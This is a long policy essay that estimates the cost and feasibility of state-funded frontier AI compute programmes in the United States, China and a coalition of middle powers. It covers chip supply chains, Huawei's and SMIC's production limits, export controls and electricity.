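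The budget is smaller still. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2027 to support the three machines and some quantum computing research, according to the American Institute of Physics. The administration proposed taking the money from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen energy. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the House has signalled it will not include the money. The Energy Department also announced $293 million for Genesis research in March 2026, but Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says this was not new money.

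At $45,000 per H100-equivalent, the three machines would cost about $12 billion to build, ten times the administration's request. If the department builds everything it has announced, private partners must be covering much of the cost. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that partners had committed more than $800 million to Genesis by July 2026, though that figure may not include the machines.

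Even the lowest reference bill, $4 billion, would take half the Office of Science's annual budget of around $8 billion. The $50 billion bill would be more than six times that budget. Congress could vote such sums, as it did for the pandemic and does every year for defence, but it would have to treat AI as a matter of national security rather than as another branch of research. Berg and Ho assumed ample political support for their project. The House's response to a request for $1.2 billion suggests that this support does not exist yet, although members might respond differently to a programme meant to match the leading companies.

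### Time for experiments

Research would still take time, even with a large budget. Berg and Ho's training run would be about 500 times larger than the largest they knew of in mid-2025, and they acknowledge that developers would first need time for tests at intermediate sizes. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than the company expected.

Suppose researchers make their models ten times larger at each step, and each step takes six months to test, train and study. A 500-fold increase would take almost three steps, or about sixteen months, however many chips they had. A government that bought all its chips at the start would have more than it could use for one large model, and the chips would lose value before it could use them all.

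This objection is serious for a crash project but less so for a continuous programme. A programme that trains a new model every few months takes the steps in order and can use its remaining chips for smaller experiments in the meantime. A newcomer would be worse off than an existing laboratory because it would still have to learn what its rivals already knew from their failed runs. This is another reason to pay an existing laboratory rather than start from nothing.

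### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

The most serious objection is that new chips might be scarcest when the government is most willing to spend money on them. Berg and Ho point out that a war, for example over Taiwan, might prompt a national project and also leave Nvidia unable to supply the hardware.

If chip shipments stopped at the end of 2026, the United States would still have 30 million to 36 million H100-equivalents, but could expect few additions for years. A programme of OpenAI's size would need about 7 million. If it then quadrupled its compute, as OpenAI has done in recent years, it would need around 27 million, or between 75% and 90% of all the AI compute in the country, and could not quadruple again.

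The price of compute would rise steeply in such a crisis, and the government would have strong reasons to allocate the remaining supply by order, as it did with metals in the Second World War. The programme might then look like part of a war economy even though its share of national income had hardly changed. But most rival laboratories would face the same shortage. If they could not get new chips either, the American programme would not need to quadruple its compute to stay at the frontier, except perhaps to keep up with Chinese developers with chips from their own factories.

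The Defense Production Act's loans and purchase commitments could help pay for more chip factories in the United States, but only if the government used them long before a crisis, because the factories take years to build.

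## What does it cost if the chips must be made at home, as China is attempting?

A government that paid for new chip factories would still depend on other countries. The machines inside the factories come mostly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and the memory that AI processors need comes mostly from South Korea. To make chips entirely at home, a state has to reproduce every step of the supply chain, and China has gone furthest in trying to do so.

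### The steps in making an AI chip

Engineers first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, the switches that carry out calculations. American companies lead in AI chip design and sell most of this software.

A factory then uses lithography to print the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. A machine projects the pattern in light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the shortest wavelength in commercial use, and export controls have kept them out of China. Chinese factories rely on older deep ultraviolet machines, which can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production and adds chances for error.

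Lithography is one part of fabrication. The factory also etches, coats and polishes the wafer, layer after layer. Manufacturers label each generation of the process in nanometres (nm). Newer generations have smaller numbers and fit more transistors into the same area.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips so that data can move in and out very quickly. Packaging then connects the processor and its memory through thousands of fine wires on a piece of silicon.

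The table shows who leads at each step. The assessments of China's position come from Epoch AI's study of whether Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can catch up with Nvidia.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon and others; Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No EUV machines of its own likely until after 2030 |
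| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, limited to 5–7 nm processes until at least 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and the smaller XMC, about two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian; a relative strength |

No country has the whole chip supply chain. The United States has the designers, one of the three large memory makers and many of the companies that make etching and coating machines, but it has no maker of EUV lithography machines and relies on Taiwan for most advanced fabrication and packaging. Even a bloc of allies would have a gap in raw materials. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but China as dominant in the critical raw materials.

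### What other countries have paid

In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body, estimated that building a self-sufficient supply chain in every major region for all its chips would take about $1 trillion or more of upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covered demand in 2019, before the AI boom. Five American technology companies are on course for over $800 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, which makes the investment look less prohibitive than it did in 2021. Skills and time are now probably harder to find than the money.

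Governments have since tried the more modest approach of bringing parts of the chain home. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and a 25% tax credit on investment in chip factories, which Congress later raised to 35%. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants for its plants in Arizona and by March 2025 had raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. The first plant began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024 and produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025. At that point the processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

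Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips made in Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those made in Taiwan. Chips account for about $43 billion of the $50 billion reference bill, using the cost shares from the example of a gigawatt data centre whose chips last five years. Buying them all from Arizona would therefore add $2 billion to $9 billion a year. That is a low price for insurance against losing Taiwan, if Arizona can make enough chips. But the Arizona plants depend on TSMC's methods, Dutch lithography machines and largely Korean memory, so the United States still lacks an independent supply chain.

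Japan is attempting something harder with Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips after Japanese firms had fallen many generations behind in advanced processors. Rapidus licenses technology from IBM. The company expected to need ¥5 trillion, and by 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $11 billion). Rapidus produced its first prototype transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027.

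Europe's Chips Act, in force since 2023, aimed to attract €43 billion of public and private money and raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors expected the share to reach only 11.7%. The German government offered Intel around €10 billion towards the largest planned factory, a €30 billion project in Germany, but Intel cancelled it, evidently for lack of customers.

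### What China spends

China has subsidised chips for longer than its rivals. Its main state chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, about $100 billion at current exchange rates, is large for an industrial subsidy but well under 0.1% of Chinese GDP a year. This figure excludes tax breaks, cheap loans and local government investment, so the true cost is higher.

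Companies pay for most of the data centres. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a forecast that the large technology companies and the three state telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025. Goldman Sachs expected the top internet companies alone to invest more than $70 billion in 2026. The Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026* reports that Alibaba's investment, largely in cloud computing and data centres, rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion (about $19 billion) in the year to March 2026.

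The state may soon pay for much more. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan to spend two trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, and state telecoms companies would run most of the sites. With related work on the electricity grid, the total would reach at least five trillion yuan. The plan was at an early stage in June 2026, and Bloomberg did not name its sources.

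As a share of GDP, China's spending is nowhere near that of a war economy. The data centre plan would cost $59 billion a year, about 0.3% of China's GDP of roughly $20 trillion. Adding the internet companies' own investment of $70 billion or more would bring the total to around 0.65%, compared with 2.4% of US GDP for the five American companies' capital spending.

The compulsion test is less clear-cut. Under the draft plan, at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from local suppliers. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the government had already told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips. Chinese companies also need approval to import the Nvidia chips that US rules still allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). The five-year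 plan that runs to 2030 calls for a national computing network to send work to underused data centres. Schaefer's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* interprets this as an effort to get more out of scarce hardware.

These measures restrict what companies may buy, most strongly where the state is paying. Private companies still decide how much to invest, raise their own capital and compete for customers. They face more state direction than American companies do, but much less than companies faced under the steel and copper quotas of the Second World War.

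### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, and its chips are much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

One reason is SMIC's equipment. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the more advanced TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. It also appears to waste more of each wafer. A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work, and if defects occur at random, it falls exponentially with the size of the chip:

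yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of these worked, there would be 0.0026 defects per mm², and at that rate only 12% of 800 mm² chips would work. AI chips are usually close to that size because larger chips do more calculations.

Huawei responded by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained two of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in the example, this would raise yield from 18% to 35%, though SMIC does not publish its actual yields. The drawback is that the 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

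SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JPMorgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of fabrication to the finished package, compared with around three at TSMC for a similar process. Other designers compete for the same factories. Cambricon, a smaller company, wanted to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers to supply it.

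But memory is the tighter limit for now. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that millions of Ascend processors would need at most 20,000 of those. China can't make enough HBM for that many processors. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory for Huawei's 2026 output comes from.

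| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore use foreign memory. Those chips supply over 40% of Huawei's compute for the year because the 910C does more arithmetic than the 950. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimate is speculative, but the stockpile is better documented. Chinese firms collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect, and they will probably use it up in 2026. Huawei also got many of the 910C's processors from TSMC through another company.

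Chinese memory production is growing quickly. CXMT's revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Higher memory prices explain part of the increase. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

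But Nvidia's suppliers are expanding too. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11%. By then, its weaker processors would hold it back almost as much as the memory shortage.

Huawei is more optimistic about its designs. In September 2026 it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

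### Where China's compute comes from

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Song and colleagues give 15% for compute on Chinese territory.

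Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute, had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents in all, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI alone.

Chinese companies can also often rent foreign machines legally. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent, according to the analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of that Chinese companies use. Machines rented abroad may help a laboratory keep up, but they aren't domestic compute in any of the three senses.

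Local chips are displacing Nvidia's in China. Nvidia once had about 95% of the market, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, Associated Press, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34% and Huawei had 28%, according to the research firm IDC (*Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, TechNode, 2026). Nvidia still shipped 678,000 AI chips there in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. However, market share is a poor guide to what the leading laboratories use, because Nvidia still dominates frontier training, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

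### The $50 billion bill with home-made chips

A government limited to domestic chips would need more of them to do the same research, and more buildings and electricity to run them. The $50 billion bill includes $43 billion for chips and about $7 billion for buildings and electricity, whose costs both depend on how much power the chips draw.

Suppose that doing the same work with domestic chips takes d times as much spending on chips and w times as much power. The bill becomes:

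$43 billion × d + $7 billion × w

Epoch AI assumes Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. On paper, the B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, or about 3.4 times as much per dollar. The two chips move data to and from memory at the same rate per dollar, and that rate often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a finished model.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that in practice a GB300 (Nvidia's B300 as part of a larger system) does the work of 2.9 to 3.3 Ascend 950DTs in inference, and that both chips use about the same energy for each piece of text. If an Ascend is half the price of a GB300, d is about 1.5, and the equal energy use makes w about 1. In training, which needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips, a GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so d is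 4 to 5. If about three Ascends draw as much power as one GB300, w is 2.6 to 3.2.

Per H100-equivalent, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, needs about 2.5 times as much money and power as xAI's site in Tennessee, which uses Nvidia chips. Horinger holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion for the xAI site.

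| Basis of comparison | Chip spending (d) | Power (w) | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 1 | 1 | $50 billion |
| Running finished models | 1.45 to 1.65 | 1 | $69 billion to $78 billion |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $125 billion |
| 4-bit arithmetic, on paper | 3.4 | 2.2 | $162 billion |
| Training | 4 to 5 | 2.6 to 3.2 | $190 billion to $237 billion |

Frontier research involves both training and running models, since research agents and much of reinforcement learning run a model many times. If the $50 billion were split evenly between training and running models, the programme would cost about $130 billion to $160 billion with domestic chips. That is 0.65% to 0.8% of China's GDP, similar to NASA's share of the American economy in 1966. Even the highest figure in the table, $237 billion, would be only 1.2% of GDP.

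The price of a domestic chip is the least certain of these inputs. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, or about $14,000 per H100-equivalent. At $40,000, a B300 costs about $16,000 per H100-equivalent. Huawei's average is low partly because half its chips use cheaper memory, and it may keep some chips for its own data centres, which would reduce its sales. But Nvidia's prices include a large profit, and a state-backed company can sell at close to cost. If it did, the price gap would mostly disappear, but the disadvantages in training and power would remain.

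The comparison of sites relies on Epoch AI's estimates of power, compute and cost, which it models from satellite images and company disclosures. Both sites come out at about $38 million per megawatt, so the cost ratio probably follows from the power ratio and is not independent evidence. Chinese data centres generally cost less to build, as Bloomberg notes, so the real cost ratio may be smaller than 2.5.

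The cost gap between Chinese and American chips has probably widened. Huawei's Ascend 910B did a third of the work of an H100 for a third of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so each dollar bought the same amount of computation. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that by 2025 Huawei's large CloudMatrix system was about half as cost-efficient as American hardware. Nvidia's next generation will do more per dollar, while SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser than its current one. A state that insisted on home-made chips would therefore have a lower p, or annual improvement in price-performance, than its rivals, and its bill would grow faster than theirs even if they all expanded compute at the same rate.

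These calculations hold only if the chips exist. A programme of OpenAI's size needs about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which would take Huawei eight years to make at its current rate. A larger budget would not get the chips much sooner, because CXMT and SMIC are already expanding and cannot buy the chipmaking machines they most need.

### Electricity

China could supply the extra power more easily than any other country. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its solar capacity alone grew from 609 GW to 887 GW in 2024, according to Chatham House, a British research institute. Solar panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather. If they average 14% of their maximum output, the panels added that year supply an average of about 39 GW.

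At Horinger's efficiency, 7 million H100-equivalents would draw about 15 GW, compared with 6 GW at Colossus 2's. The 15 GW is half the capacity of all China's data centres in 2025, which Goldman Sachs put at 30 GW, but well under half the average output of one year's new solar panels. The extra 9 GW would cost less than $5 billion a year at $60 per megawatt-hour.

Cheap and plentiful electricity lets China tolerate inefficient chips, as long as it has enough of them. But chips cost so much more than the power they use that even free electricity would cut the $125 billion bill in the table by only about $9 billion. The advantage would matter more if American laboratories ran short of power while Chinese factories were catching up in chips, but that is unlikely before 2030.

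### How close China has come

China's record can support the view that a state can approach the frontier on a peacetime budget. China spends well under 1% of GDP on AI data centres, and Goujon and colleagues rate its models on par with those of the G7 and its partners. Some of its AI work now runs on domestic chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, reportedly has about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's current customers and handle much of the later training of its models.

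The strongest evidence comes from Meituan, a delivery company that reports training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and uses about 48 billion of them for each piece of text. Training on 35 trillion pieces of text, with six operations per parameter used for each piece, took about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham finds Meituan's account plausible and estimates that the final run lasted about 33 days. The model performs on par with American companies' smaller, cheaper models.

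A rival view is that Chinese laboratories owe their position to foreign hardware and lag because they can't get enough of it. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training. K3 is one of the best Chinese models, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a British and American government test it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated cyber-attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

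Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, available for most of a year, could support a mostly domestic programme on the scale of K3. That number is well within Huawei's output. But K3 needed relatively little training compute, and the frontier would have advanced by the time such a programme finished.

Lower spending could also explain the lag, since American companies invest several times as much. But Huawei says it can't meet existing demand, which suggests that more spending would mostly have raised prices or bought foreign chips. China's spending has stayed at peacetime levels, but it has paid for a mixture of domestic, imported and smuggled hardware. No Chinese laboratory has yet trained a frontier model using only chips made in China.

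The Chinese government seems willing to accept slower progress in exchange for independence. The United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, but shipments had not begun by June 2026. By then the Chinese government had started steering companies towards local chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. Turning them down adds nothing to state spending but may set the country's laboratories back by years.

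If China's memory makers expand as fast as Epoch AI thinks possible, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Less than a year of that output would equip a programme as large as OpenAI's in 2026, about four years later.

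## Could one middle power, or a group of them, pay for a programme?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in Lawfare that the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models but never to a model itself.

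The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. It describes a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change.

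The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. It alarmed foreign governments because allies got no warning and, at first, no exemption. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. Those systems and Russia's equivalent cost tens of billions of dollars in total, and a frontier programme could cost more than that every year.

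### A costing for a coalition

Soon after the order, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated what an independent programme might cost. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes that the European Union, Canada and Australia set up a state-backed laboratory, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Over four years, the laboratory would acquire about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 GW of data centres. Leicht calls his figures informed guesses.

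| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275 billion to $300 billion |
| Political compensation | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers, until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power plants | $10 billion |
| Electricity | $3 billion |
| American AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
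| Total | $486 billion to $511 billion |

Political compensation means payments that keep voters and industries from turning against the project, such as subsidies for electricity bills and money for regions that host data centres. Buying companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada would bring in staff and technology. The project would also need American AI agents to help with its research until it had good ones of its own.

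The chips and data centres look somewhat expensive. At the middle of both ranges, each gigawatt costs about $52 billion, while Epoch AI puts the typical price at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, which may have had later, costlier chips in mind. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a data centre with Nvidia's next generation of chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At $40 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, 5.5 GW would cost $220 billion to $259 billion. The plan therefore allows a premium of roughly 10% to 30%, which Leicht attributes to the project's inexperience and to competition for chips.

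The $65 billion staff budget contains an error. It sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year, but over four years they would cost only $3 billion to $4.8 billion. About 3,000 other employees would receive $40 billion, or $3.3 million each per year, because the project would have to pay in cash what American laboratories pay in shares. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they gave up to join.

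The electricity budget is too small unless the project runs late. Running 5.5 GW for a year takes about 48 terawatt-hours (48 billion kilowatt-hours), which costs $2.9 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. If capacity grew steadily from zero over the four years, the project would use twice as much electricity, costing $5.8 billion. European industry pays roughly double the American price, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, which would raise the bill to nearly $12 billion. At Foxconn's estimate of $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, the bill would be about $14 billion.

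These two errors are small and partly cancel out, so $500 billion is a reasonable estimate of the plan's cost, but it may not be enough for a frontier programme. Three million Blackwell chips equal roughly 7 million H100-equivalents, which is about what OpenAI will have at the end of 2026. The coalition would reach that level around 2030, and OpenAI expects to have about twice as much power capacity by the end of 2027.

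The gap in research compute would be somewhat narrower. A laboratory with no customers could use nearly all its chips for research, while Anthropic used about 73% of its compute that way in early 2026. Chips also improve, so spending the same money evenly over four years would buy the coalition about 1.5 times as much compute as spending it all in the first year. But to match 12 GW of capacity, the coalition would need another 6.5 GW. At $45 billion per gigawatt, that would bring the total to about $800 billion.

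In an interview with Reed (2026) a week after the export order, Leicht expected the project's price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it would reach about $600 billion by the end of 2026. The coalition would also have to keep spending after four years. At the earlier estimate of $7.5 billion to $9 billion a year to own a gigawatt, it would pay $41 billion to $50 billion a year, plus salaries, to maintain 5.5 GW.

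### What one country would have to pay

Spending $500 billion evenly over four years comes to $125 billion a year, the same as the highest reference bill. The table compares this annual figure with round figures for each country's GDP in 2025 and its defence spending in 2024, which most of these governments have since raised. The last column compares the electricity a 5.5 GW load would use with what the country generates.

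| | GDP | $50 billion as a share of GDP | $125 billion as a share of GDP | $125 billion compared with defence spending | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.0 trillion | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.4 times | 10% |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.3 times | 5% |
| Britain | $4.0 trillion | 1.25% | 3.1% | 1.5 times | 17% |
| France | $3.4 trillion | 1.5% | 3.7% | 1.9 times | 9% |
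| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | 2.6% | 6.6% | 2.6 times | 8% |
| EU, Canada and Australia | $25 trillion | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 times | 1.3% |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | $35 trillion | 0.14% | 0.4% | 0.2 times | 0.9% |

On arithmetic alone, the larger economies could each fund the project, although Leicht writes that no government could do so alone. Germany, Japan, Britain or France would have to spend 2.5% to 3.7% of GDP for four years, about the share the United States spends on defence. The United States spent more than that on defence for decades during the Cold War without a war economy. South Korea would find it much harder, since it would have to spend 6.6% of GDP, which is above the American defence share at its 1980s peak.

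Funding a programme would be politically difficult. A British government would have to find one and a half times its defence budget for a project that might fail and has no assured customers. In the interview with Reed, Leicht doubts that any treasury would currently agree to pay its share. Germany did create a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, but it spread the spending over 12 years, and the money goes on things like railways and bridges, which voters already know they need.

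The $50 billion bill would be easier to pay, at 1% to 1.5% of GDP for the four largest of these economies, but only a government that can rent compute from an existing industry would face a bill that small. No middle power has a large enough industry, so one that wanted this much compute at home would first have to build it. Europe 2031, a scenario of how AI might develop in Europe, forecasts that all of the continent's AI data centres will total about 2 GW by the end of 2026, compared with 5 to 6 GW for OpenAI alone.

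If a $125 billion bill doubled every year, it would take 20% of German GDP in the fourth year. It would take 4% of the smaller coalition's GDP, which is heavy but still within the range of peacetime defence budgets.

A coalition could therefore afford the project far more easily, provided its members kept paying. Leicht suggests members contribute most of the money, staff and sites at the start, so that any country that left would lose its stake. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that members get access in proportion to what they contribute, and that a supermajority approve large decisions so that no single country can block them. Neither arrangement would prevent a newly elected government from choosing to spend the money elsewhere.

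### Permission to buy the chips

Nvidia could make enough chips for the project. Three million chips over four years is 750,000 a year, or about 13% of the 5.9 million that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. It shipped nearly as many to China in the first half of 2026, though those included less powerful models. Nvidia would probably like the business, because it depends on a few very large customers and wants more.

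The US government might not allow the sale. In June it briefly decided that Fable was too dangerous for foreigners to use, so it would have an obvious reason to stop them from building an equivalent. It could also restrict the project's access to American AI agents, or pressure members over trade, intelligence sharing or military support. European governments that rely on American help against Russia would find such threats hard to ignore.

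Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the coalition, the coalition would stop selling the United States what it needs to make them, including ASML's lithography machines. Nvidia would suffer directly, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against a ban. He admits this is a very risky bet.

The threat would work only if the coalition could bear the American response. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce, doubts that any middle power could. US rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. Brookings warns against using these supplies as a weapon at all, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

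The likely membership weakens the shield further. South Korea makes most of the memory that AI chips need and Japan supplies important materials and machines, but Leicht thinks neither would join reliably, because both depend on the United States for their security. The three members he does expect have ASML, some raw materials and a large market. That may be enough to make a ban damaging to the United States, but the full group could threaten much more damage.

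The United States may object to rival groupings. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that the EU, Japan and South Korea have joined. According to the draft, membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is probably aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether the department ever sent it, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers.

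Access to chips is therefore a better reason to form a coalition than cost. Germany alone could find $125 billion a year if it badly wanted to, but it would have little chance of making the United States sell it the chips.

### Electricity and delay

A coalition would have enough electricity, since the project would need 5.5 GW, about 1% of what its members generate. Some single countries would too. France, for example, exported a net 89 TWh of electricity in 2024, nearly twice what the project would use in a year. Britain would need the equivalent of 17% of its generation, and could hardly supply that within four years without taking power from other users.

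Connecting a data centre to the grid is usually harder than finding the electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries. It estimates what the data centre is worth to its owner from construction costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus the value left at the end. An American site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

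| Setback | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Electricity is a small part of the cost, and chips cost about the same everywhere. But a delay postpones all the revenue, and the owner may be paying interest in the meantime.

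Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site takes 22 months to go from final permits to its first working chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. These are rough medians drawn partly from announced schedules, so the order of the countries is more reliable than the exact figures. The UAE estimate leaves out the effects of the war with Iran.

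A state laboratory with no customers would lose no revenue from a delay, so the model's dollar figures don't apply to it directly, but it would still lose time. A German site that took 42 months would run for only the last six months of a four-year project. Leicht hopes for a frontier model about two years after the launch, when few of the coalition's own data centres would be open.

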